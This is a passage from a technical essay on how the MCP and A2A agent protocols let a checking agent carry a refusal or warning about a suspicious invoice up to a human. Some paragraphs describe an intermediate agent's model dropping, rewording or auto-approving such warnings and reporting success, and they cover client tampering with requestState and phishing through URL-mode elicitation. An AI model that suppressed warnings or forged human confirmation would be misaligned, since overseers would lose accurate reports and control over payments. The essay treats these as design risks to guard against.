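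### The Tasks extension has no "rejected"

A careful check of thirty invoices may take too long for a client to wait for the result. MCP has an optional Tasks extension for slow work, specified in the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. If B's client declares support for it, C's server may answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. B then checks the task's status every few seconds with `tasks/get`. C's server alone decides whether to create a task, and it can do so only for tool calls.

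An MCP task can have five statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the task contains |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The operation is in progress | Status information only |
| `input_required` | The server needs something from the client, such as an answer from its user | The server's questions |
| `completed` | The operation finished | The tool's result |
| `failed` | A JSON-RPC error occurred | The error |
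| `cancelled` | The operation stopped before completion | Status information only |

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* explains that the last three statuses are terminal. There is no status for a refusal, so C has to use one of the five.

Under the specification, C can use the status "failed" only if it sends a protocol error. A result with `isError: true` MUST go under "completed". If C sends a protocol error with a code such as 4001 and its reasons in `data`, B's software can recognise the code, but B's model may never see the reasons.

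"Cancelled" is a poor fit for C's objection to the payment, even though the definition does not specify who must cancel the task. A cancelled task has no field for a result or an error, so C could explain its objection only in an optional one-line status message. An operator who saw the status would also probably assume that B had withdrawn the request.

That leaves "completed". C's developer has to choose between a status that monitoring software will notice and a result that B's model SHOULD see.

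### "Completed" changed its meaning twice

MCP's maintainers have gone back and forth on what a tool error does to a task.

*SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, October 2025) proposed the first design, which had seven task statuses, none of them "rejected". A task failed only if the task machinery itself had an error. If a tool returned a result with `isError: true`, the task's status was still "completed".

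The MCP version released a month later had the opposite rule. In the 2025-11-25 edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, "failed" meant that the request did not complete successfully, explicitly including tool results with `isError: true`. Tasks was part of the core protocol then, and the maintainers marked it as experimental.

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 release moved tasks from the core to an extension, which *Key Changes* lists as a major change. The extension restored the original rule.

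| Version | Status after `isError: true` | What "failed" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, October 2025 | completed | Errors in the task machinery |
| 2025-11-25, experimental | failed | Any request that did not succeed |
| Tasks extension, 2026 | completed | JSON-RPC errors only |

SEP-2663, the proposal behind the extension, gives several reasons why the Model Context Protocol needed a new design, none of which concerns `isError`. Clients had to fetch the list of tools before they knew which ones accepted tasks. The method for collecting a result kept the connection open until the work was finished. Servers also had no safe way to list a client's tasks after the protocol dropped sessions.

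The proposal explains the change to `isError` in a single sentence, which states that the rule keeps a "strong separation" between protocol faults and other faults. In *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Vaswani (2026) also presents the change as a clearer separation of the two.

The rule follows from the requirement that `tasks/get` return exactly what the original call would have returned without a task. A refusal without a task arrives as a result, so with a task it arrives as a completed task containing that result. Under the 2025 rule, the same refusal was a result if C answered at once and a failure if C used a task. Removing that inconsistency makes client libraries easier to write, since they can wait for the task in the background and then return an ordinary result.

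Both rules handle refusals badly. The 2025 rule made a refusal look like a fault, which can lead to retries, while the current rule makes it look like success, which can lead B to carry on. The current rule is more dangerous when a payment is involved, because code that misreads "completed" may pay, whereas code that misreads "failed" will most likely ask again or give up.

In the 2025 version, B could also fetch the result of a failed task, including the `isError` flag, so a refusal had both a status that attracted attention and an explanation. The extension keeps the explanation but no longer gives a refusal that status.

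Official libraries document both rules. For version 1 of the C# library, the Model Context Protocol's *Enum McpTaskStatus* still includes tool errors under "failed". For version 2, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* guide specifies that such results are "not promoted to Failed". The two versions cannot exchange tasks, so they fall back to ordinary results, and no single task should be subject to both rules. But a company that runs some agents on each version and adds up their statuses would count identical refusals as failures under version 1 and completions under version 2.

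### Thirty invoices on a dashboard

Here is the whole exchange for invoice 0412 under the current rules. B calls `clear_invoice` and declares support for tasks. C's server creates a task with the status `working`. C reads the contract and refuses. On its next request for the status, B receives:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 14,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "taskId": "7c1e-0412",
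   "status": "completed",
   "createdAt": "2026-12-03T09:12:00Z",
   "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-03T09:14:00Z",
   "ttlMs": 3600000,
   "pollIntervalMs": 5000,
   "result": {
     "content": [{"type": "text",
       "text": "I will not clear invoice 0412. The bank account does not match the contract."}],
     "isError": true}}}
```

(A real server would use an identifier that nobody can guess.) A program has to read past `complete`, `completed` and then `isError` to the text before it can tell that C refused.

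Suppose B sends thirty invoices as thirty separate calls. C clears 28 of them and refuses invoice 0412, and on one more the connection to the contract archive breaks. The finance department has a dashboard that counts tasks by status. Assuming that C's developer picks the closest label each protocol allows, the dashboard would show:

| Protocol | Completed | Failed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
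| MCP 2025-11-25 | 28 | 2 | no such status |
| MCP Tasks extension | 30 | 0 | no such status |

Under the extension, the dashboard's counts show no problems that morning, even though C has refused to clear 48,000 euros and another invoice has not been checked.

As with A2A, counting web errors would not help. Coralogix, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the matter, warns that a monitor that watches only status codes will report a healthy server after an MCP tool call fails.

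B's own code can make the same mistake. The C# library has a helper method that waits for a task and returns its result. It throws an exception if the task failed or was cancelled, but it returns C's refusal like any other result. If a developer wraps the call in the usual error handling and forgets to check the `isError` property, the code will go on to the payment step.

A better dashboard would also count `isError` and show 28 clean results and two errors, but it would still count a refusal and a broken connection together. To separate them, it would have to read C's `decision` field, so somebody in the finance department would have to know C's schema.

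### Does a tool need to refuse?

MCP has no rejected status, which is somewhat defensible because its tools are for work such as querying databases, calling other programs and doing calculations. A currency converter, for example, can convert the amount of a purchase or fail to, but deciding whether the purchase should go ahead is not part of its function. Adding a status for refusal would just give thousands of developers another case to handle.

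MCP's design gives the power to refuse to people on the client's side. There SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call, and clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. If a finance director sees "clear invoice 0412, 48,000 euros?" and clicks no, C never receives the call.

The narrow meaning of "failed" is also useful to engineers. They usually have to fix a protocol error themselves, whereas a model that enters last year's date can correct itself in seconds. If every such mistake counted as a failed task, engineers would soon ignore the failure count.

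These arguments are weaker when the tool is an agent. B may have no human to ask, because it is a program that works for A. A request for confirmation on B's side goes to whatever A's developers have put there, which could be a rule that always answers yes.

Even with a human present, approval comes too early, because the director would be approving the call before C has opened the contract. At that point nobody in the chain knows that the account has changed, and the request looks like every other invoice this month. C's objection depends on what it finds during the call, so a confirmation beforehand cannot replace that objection.

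Some simple tools refuse too. A bank's payment software may block any transfer to an account on a list, but its developer wrote that rule and can list the possible outcomes in an output schema. An agent can object for reasons its developer never thought of. For example, C might notice that a contract carries the signature of someone who had left the company before the date of signing. A schema with the outcomes "cleared", "refused" and "unable" can still hold that objection if it has a free-text field for the reason, but a schema with a fixed list of reason codes might not.

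MCP's designers knew early on that some tools would have agents behind them. Bansal and Chang's proposal lists six uses at Amazon and its customers that called for tasks. One is a system of agents that answer customers' questions and communicate over MCP, and another is a research tool that starts several research agents. In the first, slow agents hold up the others, and in the second, the caller cannot tell whether the research is still running. Tasks address these timing problems well, but none of the six cases involves an agent that declines the work.

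## Can an agent keep working and still send a warning?

Suppose the file for invoice 0412 also contains a letter from the supplier announcing the new bank account. The letter looks genuine, so C clears the invoice. But anyone who can fake an invoice could also have faked the letter, so C still concludes that the finance director should phone the supplier before the payment is sent.

Neither A2A nor MCP has a state for "completed, with concerns". C reports a completed task in A2A, or returns an ordinary result without the `isError` flag in MCP, just as it does for an invoice with nothing wrong.

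Financial auditors do have such a category. An auditor who broadly accepts a company's accounts but has a reservation about one item issues a "qualified opinion", and a lender can see from the label that there is something to read. A similar state for agents might wear out quickly, though. Language models attach caveats to a lot of what they write, and if half of all tasks ended "with concerns", developers would soon treat that state as plain completion. It is also reasonable to keep the question of whether the work is finished apart from the question of whether something is wrong. But then the concern needs a place of its own, and there are eight candidates:

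| Place | Meant for | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MCP log message | B's client, or whoever watches it | Only what B's client saves |
| MCP content block with annotations | The "user", the model or both | Part of the result that B receives |
| MCP `statusMessage` | The user or the model | The latest text, until C's server discards the task |
| MCP structured field for concerns | B's code, and sometimes its model | Part of the result that B receives |
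| A2A message on the "working" status | B | Whatever C's server keeps in the history |
| A2A message on the "completed" status | B | The message, until C's server deletes the task |
| A2A artifact | B | The artifact, until C's server deletes the task |
| A2A metadata | Anyone who knows the keys | The same as for the object it is attached to |

Neither protocol obliges anyone to read a warning in any of these places.

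### Log messages

An MCP server can send log messages while it works on a request. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) takes its eight severity levels from syslog, a long-established standard for system logs: debug, info, notice, warning, error, critical, alert and emergency. C's concern could look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "notifications/message",
 "params": {"level": "warning", "logger": "invoice-check",
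   "data": {"invoice": "0412",
            "concern": "The bank account changed on 1 December and does not match the contract."}}}
```

Log messages are the only place in either protocol with a standard label that means "warning". C's server MUST NOT send any unless B sets a log level in the `_meta` field of its call. If B asks only for "error" and above, it won't get warnings either. So B's developer has to decide whether to receive warnings before anyone knows whether there will be any.

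The levels also describe the health of software. The specification's example for "warning" is the use of a deprecated feature, and its example for "alert" is data corruption. C's software is working, so a developer who filters the log for faults could easily miss a remark about a bank account. Log messages also MUST NOT contain personal identifying information, so if the supplier is a sole trader, C may have to leave out the account numbers that are its evidence.

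Clients MAY display log messages and MAY save them. If B's client does neither, no record of the message remains, because log messages are not part of the result. C cannot tell whether B received the message, since notifications get no reply. If C's server runs the check as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) task, C cannot send log messages about it, because the protocol's Tasks extension does not support them.

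### Why MCP is dropping them

The July 2026 version deprecates logging. Existing software can keep using it for now, but new implementations SHOULD NOT adopt it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) registry of deprecated features allows logging to be removed as early as the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives two reasons for deprecating logging. Developers already have mature, widely used logging tools that do the job better than an application protocol, and message types and severity levels add work for everyone who builds a client or server, with little benefit.

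This is convincing for debugging output, because an agent that wants an invoice checked has no use for a list of the functions C's program entered and left. As replacements, the specification recommends stderr, the stream to which a program on the same machine writes its diagnostics, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and other records of what software does.

The replacements change who receives C's concern. If B's client started C as a program on its own machine, B's operator can at least capture what C writes to stderr. If C runs at another company, its stderr and OpenTelemetry records normally go to that company's engineers. mcpkit's *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, a migration guide for a Go library, tells developers to write log messages to their "own log sink" instead of sending them to the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* lists the official Python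 library's `ctx.warning()`, which seems to fit C's need, among the retired calls and says, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it."

C's doubt about a 48,000-euro payment would then appear among notes about slow database queries, where an engineer with no authority over payments might find it on Monday. B would never receive it, so B could not pass it on even if B's developer wanted that.

OpenTelemetry could still help after the event. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the July version documents how MCP requests can carry OpenTelemetry trace identifiers, which engineers can use to match B's call with C's records. If the money disappears, an investigator with access to both companies' records could establish that C had raised the concern in time, but the director needed to know before the payment.

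### A warning marked for the "user"

MCP keeps another mechanism that looks much more promising. Every block of content in a tool result can have annotations, which are optional notes on how the client should use it. `audience` can be "user", "assistant" or both, `priority` is a number from 0 to 1, and `lastModified` is a date. C can use them to mark its warning as the most important thing in the result, and as meant for a person:

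```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [
   {"type": "text",
    "text": "The bank account on invoice 0412 changed on 1 December and does not match the contract. The finance director should confirm the new account by phone before anyone pays.",
    "annotations": {"audience": ["user"], "priority": 1.0}},
   {"type": "text",
    "text": "Invoice 0412 is cleared for payment."}]}
```

Annotations are the closest that ordinary results in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) come to addressing an objection to someone above B. MCP describes a priority of 1 as "effectively required", but the same page introduces all annotations as hints, and the description contains none of the capitalized keywords that create obligations. MCP's schema reference defines priority as importance "for operating the server", so it was probably not designed to convey how much money is at stake. A server can also mark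 every block 1.0.

The word "user" is the larger problem, because the director is not using B's client. B is a program working for A, and the director is one step further up. MCP's definition of `audience` does not cover a client that no person is using. The Agent Client Protocol's *Content* is clearer and defines "user" as the person using the client. That protocol, which connects coding agents to editors and is unrelated to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, borrows MCP's annotations and adds a rule that clients SHOULD show text content. Neither the definition nor the rule would help C much, since nobody is using B's client.

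B could copy the block unchanged into its own answer to A. The annotation would then reach a client that the director actually uses, and "user" would finally mean what C intended. That would be the best outcome, and MCP permits it. MCP equally permits all of the following:

- B's client treats the block as meant for human eyes, keeps it from B's model, and displays it on a screen that nobody watches. The model reads only "Invoice 0412 is cleared for payment" and pays.
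- B's model reads the warning and tells A that the invoice was "cleared, with a minor data discrepancy".
- B copies the text but drops the annotations, or lowers the priority to 0.2.
- B discards the block, pays, and reports success.

The first of these bothers me-too designs least and C most, because C's own label caused it.

A client's developer might copy the audience filter from a chat application, where it works well because a person sees the screen.

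### Which clients act on the marks?

There seems to be no published count of the MCP clients that honour `audience` or `priority`. At least one platform does honour `audience`. IBM's guide to watsonx Orchestrate, a product for building agents, describes what happens to text from tools written with its Python library:

| Audience | Does the agent reason about the text? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
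| user | Not in a way that triggers further actions | The exact text |
| assistant | Yes | The agent's own summary |
| both | Yes | The agent's own message, which may differ from the original |

If B worked like this, C would have to choose between having its warning shown word for word and having B's agent consider it. With the audience "user", the user sees the exact text, but B's agent does not consider it before the next step, the payment. With "both", the agent might hold the payment, but it would reword the warning. The behavior in IBM's table changes if the tool also returns a form for the user to fill in. The platform then treats the response as final, skips the agent's reasoning, and shows text marked for both audiences exactly as written.

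Evidence from other clients concerns a more basic matter, which is whether the text arrives at all. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey last updated in June 2026, examined the source code of 19 open-source MCP clients (two of them versions of one project). A tool result can hold text in `content` and data in `structuredContent`, and the survey recorded which of them each client passes to its model when a result has both:

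| What the model receives | Clients |
|---|---|
| Only `content` | 10 |
| Only `structuredContent` | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

The survey does not cover annotations, but it shows that they cannot ensure a warning reaches the model. In four of the 19 clients, the model never receives C's annotated block if the result also contains structured data, whatever the block's priority. One of the ten clients in the first row, crewAI, reads only the first block of text, so it misses a warning in the second block.

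People and models can also receive different things from the same tool result. Jim_Beno reported such a case on the forum of the code editor Cursor, in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*. A reply confirmed that when a result has structured data but no text, Cursor can show the data on screen but give its model an empty result, and called this unintended.

Van Gent's proposal also deprecated "roots", which a client uses to tell a server which folders to work in, partly because servers are not required to respect them, which makes them less useful. This argument fits annotations rather well, since clients are not required to respect those either.

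### A field of C's own

C's developer can avoid some of this by adding a list of concerns to the tool's output schema:

```json
"outputSchema": {"type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cleared", "refused", "unable"]},
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "concerns": {"type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "text": {"type": "string"},
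          "hold_payment": {"type": "boolean"}},
        "required": ["text", "hold_payment"]}}},
  "required": ["decision", "reason", "concerns"]}
```

Because `concerns` is required, C has to send an empty list when it has none, so B can tell a checker with no concerns from one that never reports any. B's developer can also write one line of code that stops the payment whenever `hold_payment` is true, without relying on a model to interpret the text. No other option in MCP gives B's software such a definite signal to act on.

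Like the `decision` field, it works only if B's developer has written code for C's tool. C should also repeat the warning in the first text block, because ten of the 19 clients in the survey would otherwise not pass it to their models.

If C's server runs the check as an MCP task, C can also put the warning in the task's `statusMessage`. The specification suggests using this field for progress reports while a task is working and for summaries once it is completed. The message MAY be shown to the user or the model. A dashboard that lists tasks could show "Cleared, but the bank account changed on 1 December" beside the word "completed".

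But a task has only one `statusMessage` at a time. If C mentions the account while it is working and ends with "Check finished", the last message replaces the warning, and B may never see the warning if it didn't ask for the status in between. The field is also separate from the tool's result, so if a client library waits for the task and passes only the result to B's code, that code doesn't receive the warning.

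### Warnings in A2A

A2A has no log messages, no severity levels and no `audience` field. According to Google Cloud's reference, the role on C's message, `ROLE_AGENT`, means only that the server sent it to the client. C can write "for the finance director" in the text, but it has no standard field for naming the intended reader.

C can attach the warning to a status update while it is still working, so B could learn of the problem before the clearance arrives and get ready to hold the payment. But B has to be following the task's updates, and the warning, like any progress message, may be missing from the final record. Even if C's server keeps it in the task's history, B can limit how many messages it fetches, down to zero, and the server may return fewer than B allows.

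A message on the "completed" status is safer, and C can also put the full warning in the artifact that holds the clearance:

```json
{"id": "task-90", "contextId": "ctx-12",
 "status": {
   "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
   "message": {
     "messageId": "msg-c-7", "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
     "parts": [{"text": "Cleared, with a warning about the bank account."}]}},
 "artifacts": [
   {"artifactId": "art-1", "name": "Clearance of invoice 0412",
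    "parts": [
      {"data": {"invoice": "0412", "cleared": true}},
      {"text": "The bank account changed on 1 December and does not match the contract. The finance director should confirm the new account by phone before anyone pays.",
       "metadata": {"severity": "warning", "for": "finance director"}}]}]}
```

C could also have put the warning in a separate, named artifact, which would be easier for a person to find in the record. But code that looks for the clearance would probably read only the clearance artifact and ignore the warning. If both are in one artifact, B cannot forward it intact without including the warning. B can still take the artifact apart, or write a new one for A that contains only `"cleared": true`. C's version would remain on C's server, in a task between B and C that the director probably doesn't know about.

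The `metadata` in the example is the least reliable part, because B's software can't be expected to check `severity` or `for` unless the two developers agreed on these keys or both use a custom extension that defines them.

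## Can a request for human input bring an objection to a person?

C can also withhold the clearance and ask whether the finance director has confirmed the new account by phone. Unlike a warning, a question stops the check until C gets an answer. In A2A, C would use the input-required state. In MCP, it would use elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information through the client. In both protocols, the question goes to B first.

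### How elicitation works

Until July 2026, an MCP server could put a question to the client while the original call stayed open. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains why this was awkward for services that run on many machines: they had to keep one machine waiting for the user, or share the state of the call between machines. Under the current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends the call early and asks the client to come back:

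1. B calls `clear_invoice` and declares in the call's `_meta` field that its client supports elicitation.
2. C reads the contract, finds the wrong account, and returns a result of type "input_required" with a question in it.
3. B's client gets an answer from somewhere.
4. B's client makes the same call again, with a new identifier and the answer attached.
5. C returns its final result or asks another question.

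C's objection, written as a question with a yes/no field, could look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 21,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "director_check": {
       "method": "elicitation/create",
       "params": {
         "mode": "form",
         "message": "Nobody should pay invoice 0412 (48,000 euros) yet. The bank account on it changed on 1 December and does not match the contract. Has the finance director confirmed the new account by phone?",
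         "requestedSchema": {
           "type": "object",
           "properties": {
             "confirmed_by_phone": {"type": "boolean", "default": false}},
           "required": ["confirmed_by_phone"]}}}},
   "requestState": "protected-string-from-C"}}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* requires a `message` explaining to a human why the server needs the interaction, so C has a better-defined place for its reasons here than in an ordinary MCP error. The form is deliberately limited to text, numbers, yes/no fields and choices from a list. It cannot hold nested data or attachments, so C cannot enclose the contract.

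C's developer set the default to `false` because clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in before the user sees the form, and a busy director might submit a form that already contained a "yes".

If the answer is yes, B's client calls again (again without the `_meta` field, for brevity):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 22, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "clear_invoice",
   "arguments": {"invoice": "0412", "amount_eur": 48000},
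   "inputResponses": {
     "director_check": {"action": "accept",
                        "content": {"confirmed_by_phone": true}}},
   "requestState": "protected-string-from-C"}}
```

### "Accept" can mean no

The `action` in a reply is "accept", "decline" or "cancel". With a yes/no field, that gives C four cases to handle:

| Reply | What it means if the director gave it | What C should do |
|---|---|---|
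| accept, with `true` | The supplier confirmed the account by phone | Clear the invoice |
| accept, with `false` | Nobody has confirmed the account | Refuse |
| decline | The director chose not to answer | Refuse |
| cancel | The director closed the form without choosing, or it never loaded | Hold the invoice and ask again later |

"Accept" means only that the user submitted the form. If C's code checks the action but not the field, it will clear the invoice even after the director has answered "no". The official C# library's shorthand, `IsAccepted`, makes this mistake easy. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)* guide uses the example of a tool that closes a support ticket, where checking the action is enough to stop the tool if the user says no, but C needs to check both the action and the field. Alternatively, C could ask with an empty form, which the library allows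 for plain confirmations, so that "accept" means yes.

### What requestState protects

C's server does not have to store the first call. It can put whatever it needs in `requestState`, a string that B's client must send back unchanged, without trying to read it.

The server must still assume that an attacker may have changed the returned string. Körbächer describes a tool that asks the user before it deletes three files and records its progress in an unprotected string. A malicious client changes "step 1" to "step 2" and substitutes a different file. The tool then resumes as if the user had agreed, and deletes the wrong file. If the string affects authorization or business logic, the server MUST protect it, for example with a cryptographic code that exposes any change.

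Model Context Protocol servers SHOULD also tie the string to the authenticated client and the details of the original call, and give it a short expiry. With these checks, B could not use the director's confirmation of invoice 0412 to clear invoice 0413.

None of this protects the answer, since B doesn't need to tamper with C's string if it can write `true` in the form. The short expiry also works better for a user at a screen than for a director who is in meetings until the evening. C can set a longer expiry or ask again after the first request expires.

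### B may have nobody to ask

The client MUST provide an interface that makes clear which server is requesting information, offer ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review and change a form before sending it. It SHOULD also make clear what information the server is requesting and why.

Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes clients of this kind. The agent shows the user which server sent the request, the reason for it and the form, and the user can submit, decline or cancel. If the director used B directly and B worked like this, C's objection would reach a person who could act on it.

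But the director talks to A, and B is a program in the middle. On a strict reading, a client without a user interface cannot meet these duties and should not declare support for elicitation. The official Python library does not enforce that reading. It treats a client as supporting elicitation once the developer registers a callback, which is a function that answers elicitations. The Model Context Protocol's *Client callbacks* states, "Registering a callback is the declaration." C can therefore tell only that B's code contains such a function, not whether a person is there.

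Such a function can be very short. In *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, from the Ruby library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the example function always replies "accept" with the name Alice, and the library then repeats the call automatically. FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP software, treats any data the function returns as an acceptance unless the developer chooses another action.

*Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, has a more worrying example. A client asks a tool to delete a file called `important-file` from cloud storage. The server asks for confirmation, and the sample code prints the question and immediately answers yes. Another sample leaves a place for the developer's own user interface instead, and the samples are short because they only illustrate a message format. Still, a developer in a hurry could copy the deletion sample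 into B and have a working payments agent that confirms everything.

Some automatic answers are intentional. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a hook, code supplied by its operator, when a Model Context Protocol server requests user input. It can run another after the user responds, before the reply goes back to the server. Runloop's *Type Alias ElicitationHookSpecificOutput* documents the format such a hook can use to "programmatically accept or decline" a request. This is sensible if a tool keeps asking which currency to use and the answer is always euros, but dangerous if the same code also answers a question about a changed bank account.

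C cannot tell these cases apart, because the reply contains an action and perhaps some content, but no signature or other indication of who or what produced it. Model Context Protocol defines "accept" as explicit approval by the user, but its page on round trips also describes clients gathering information "from the user or other sources".

Adding a field for the director's name would not be enough, because servers MUST NOT rely on a client-supplied identity without verifying it. C could also ask for the telephone number dialled and the name of the person who answered. A model would then have to invent two details that an investigator could later check. This might discourage a careless yes but would not prevent one.

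### If C is not allowed to ask

If B does not declare support for elicitation, C MUST NOT send the question. Advice on what C should do instead varies. AWS suggests a fallback "such as using default values or skipping the operation". The C# guide suggests an optional argument, so that the caller or its model can supply the missing answer in a new call. Körbächer recommends a clean refusal if a destructive operation depends on the answer.

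For C, refusing is the only safe choice of the three, unless "skipping the operation" means leaving the invoice uncleared. The C# guide's approach works for its own example, in which a model has to state why it is closing a support ticket. But a `director_confirmed` argument on `clear_invoice` would let B's model supply the confirmation that C needs from a person.

An elicitation cannot replace the refusals described earlier, because B decides with each call whether C may ask for human input. C's developer therefore has to write both.

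### Proxies forward questions, but B is not a proxy

Some existing software does pass elicitations up a chain. A proxy, or gateway, sits between an MCP client and a server and relays their messages:

| Software | What it does with a server's question |
|---|---|
| Aklivity MCP Gateway | Relays the question and the answer unchanged |
| AWS AgentCore Gateway | Forwards the question; in the older form it replaces the request's identifier |
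| FastMCP proxy | Forwards the question by default |

Aklivity's *Elicitation* describes the relay as working "without unwrapping or interpreting either one", but it covers the older form of elicitation, in which the server sends a separate request. FastMCP still lists elicitation among the features its current Model Context Protocol proxy forwards automatically. It says that in version 2 the operator could turn off forwarding for individual features.

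AWS's gateway also declares support for elicitation to the server only if its own client has declared support. If every agent did the same, B would offer to take C's question only when A had offered to take B's. A could still answer with code instead of asking a person, but C would not send its question to an agent that had nowhere to pass it on.

These proxies show that forwarding is practical. But B is an agent, and its call to C is separate from A's call to B. B may have chosen C itself, and A may not know that C exists. To pass the question up, B's developer would have to:

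- answer A's call with a new "input_required" result that contains C's message and form,
- store C's `requestState` inside B's own, and
- take it out again when A returns with the answer, and send both to C.

The protocol permits all this but doesn't require it. Even if B does it perfectly, A's client has to show the director which server sent the request, and for A that server is B. An elicitation has no field for naming an agent further down the chain as the original author. C can begin its message with its own name, but the name reaches the director only if every agent in between copies the text.

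### A page that B cannot read

Elicitation has a second mode. In URL mode, C sends a link instead of a form:

```json
{"method": "elicitation/create",
 "params": {
   "mode": "url",
   "url": "https://checks.example.com/invoices/0412",
   "message": "The bank account on invoice 0412 does not match the contract. The finance director should review it on this page before anyone pays."}}
```

The client asks the user for consent and opens the link in a browser. The page's contents and the user's input there do not pass through the client, its model or any MCP servers in between. "Accept" now means only that the user agreed to open the page. C's server must separately determine whether the director has finished there. When B calls again, the server either returns the final result or asks again.

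C could put the invoice, the contract and both account numbers on the page in its own words, and B could not shorten them. B also could not release the payment by automatically answering "accept", because C would see that nobody had confirmed anything on the page. If C checked who logged in, B could still block the director's answer but could not easily invent one.

A person still has to receive the link. Clients MUST show the full address and get explicit consent before opening it, but B has no one to show it to, so B would have to pass the link up to A, as with a form. AWS's sample code for this mode opens a browser on the machine that runs the client and waits for someone to press Enter, which could take a long time if B runs in a data centre. Forms and links are also separate capabilities, so a client may support only one of them.

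Login is a harder problem because an attacker could use URL mode for phishing. Alice could trigger a request and then trick Bob into opening her link. If Bob logs in, the server attaches his access to Alice's account. Servers therefore MUST ensure that the person who completes the page is the user who started the request through the client.

In the invoice case, an honest director looks a lot like Bob, because B started the request, perhaps with its own service account, and the director is a different party who opens the link. The rule that stops the attack may also block the director's confirmation, unless C already knows that B is acting for this particular director.

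C could make the connection if B's access token identified both the director and the agents acting for the director. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, sketches such a token, with a person as the subject and two agents listed as acting for that person. AGNTCY's identity service does not issue such tokens yet.

A director might also reasonably distrust the link, because fraud training teaches people not to click links to unfamiliar companies' websites in unexpected messages about payments. The director's company would have to introduce C's website to its finance staff beforehand.

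The specification describes URL mode as a tool for logins, payments and other sensitive operations. It does not forbid a page that explains an objection, and checking a 48,000-euro payment is close to the intended use. But URL mode was only introduced in November 2025, and its design may still change.

### "User input" in A2A

Under A2A, C would put the same question in the status message of an input-required task. That state calls for "user input", but as noted earlier, A2A gives the role "user" to anything a client sends. So this is a valid answer to C's question, whoever or whatever wrote it:

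```json
{"message": {
   "messageId": "msg-b-3", "taskId": "task-91", "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text": "Yes, the finance director has confirmed the account. Please continue."}]}}
```

A2A has no standard form for the question and no equivalent of MCP's three replies, so C has to work out from free text whether B has confirmed the account, declined to answer or misunderstood.

A remote agent's question can easily go no further than the client that receives it. When a remote agent asks for input, AG2's client calls a local function with the question and continues with whatever the function returns. In the example in AG2's *Advanced*, a person types the answer at a terminal. According to the guide, the server's question does not appear in the final response text. That keeps the output tidy for most questions, but if B worked this way and its operator typed "yes", A would receive a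 clearance with no sign that C had stopped to ask.

The auth-required state suits C's purpose better than input-required in one respect, since C can get the answer without B relaying it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets B pass an authorization request to A by pausing its own task, but the passage that says so doesn't mention input-required. C then receives the credential outside the A2A exchange, unless the agents have arranged otherwise, and may continue without any message from B. With input-required, the answer normally comes from B. If C treats the director's confirmation as an authorization, it can arrange to get it directly, much as with an MCP link.

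AGNTCY gives a good reason for taking such a request to the top of the chain. The person there can see both the goal they delegated and the action that an agent several steps down now proposes, and they need both to judge the request. But A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. C's developer would have to specify that the director's approval covers only this account for this invoice.

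### Asking and objecting

Asking a question has one clear advantage over the other ways C could object through MCP. If a server asks for input and the client has no function to answer it, the Ruby library raises an error, so the program does not treat the question as a final result. A refusal sent under MCP's "completed" status, however, can be mistaken for a finished check.

B's model may answer the question itself, because it has a list of invoices to pay and a "yes" lets it continue. That answer might not be dishonest. The director asked for the month's invoices to be paid, and a model could reasonably, though wrongly, take that as approval of this one.

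An objection doesn't need an answer. If C concludes that an invoice is certainly fake, it has nothing to ask, and "Do you want me to clear it anyway?" would offer a choice that C's operator may not want anyone to have. Asking a question can also keep C from refusing at all, because Model Context Protocol servers MUST NOT assume that the client will answer or call again. If B goes to another checker, C's question goes unanswered, and an investigator who searches C's results for refusals will not find one.

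C may repeat its request if the first answer seems doubtful, but this helps little when software is replying. A function that always returns yes will do so in all ten rounds that the Ruby, TypeScript and Python libraries allow by default.

C's developer can reduce the damage in two ways. The first is to repeat the objection in the final result, for example, "Cleared after the client reported a phone confirmation; the account still differs from the contract." Otherwise the result may contain only the clearance, leaving the reasons in an earlier message that A never saw. The second is to treat a reply to the form as a report from B and keep the invoice on hold until the director logs in to C's own page.

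## Did older agent languages express refusal better?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers designed agent languages in which every message named the act it performed, so software could tell a refusal from a failure by the message's first word.

The best-known older agent languages are the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and its successor, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents' Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). Both build on speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a soccer referee, who can make something a foul by saying "foul", which a player can't do. KQML has labels called performatives, such as `tell` and `ask-if`. FIPA-ACL calls its labels "communicative acts" and defines 22 of them,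 according to *CoordX Types* (2026).

### Four ways to say no

FIPA (2002) defines these acts in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*. Four of them matter here:

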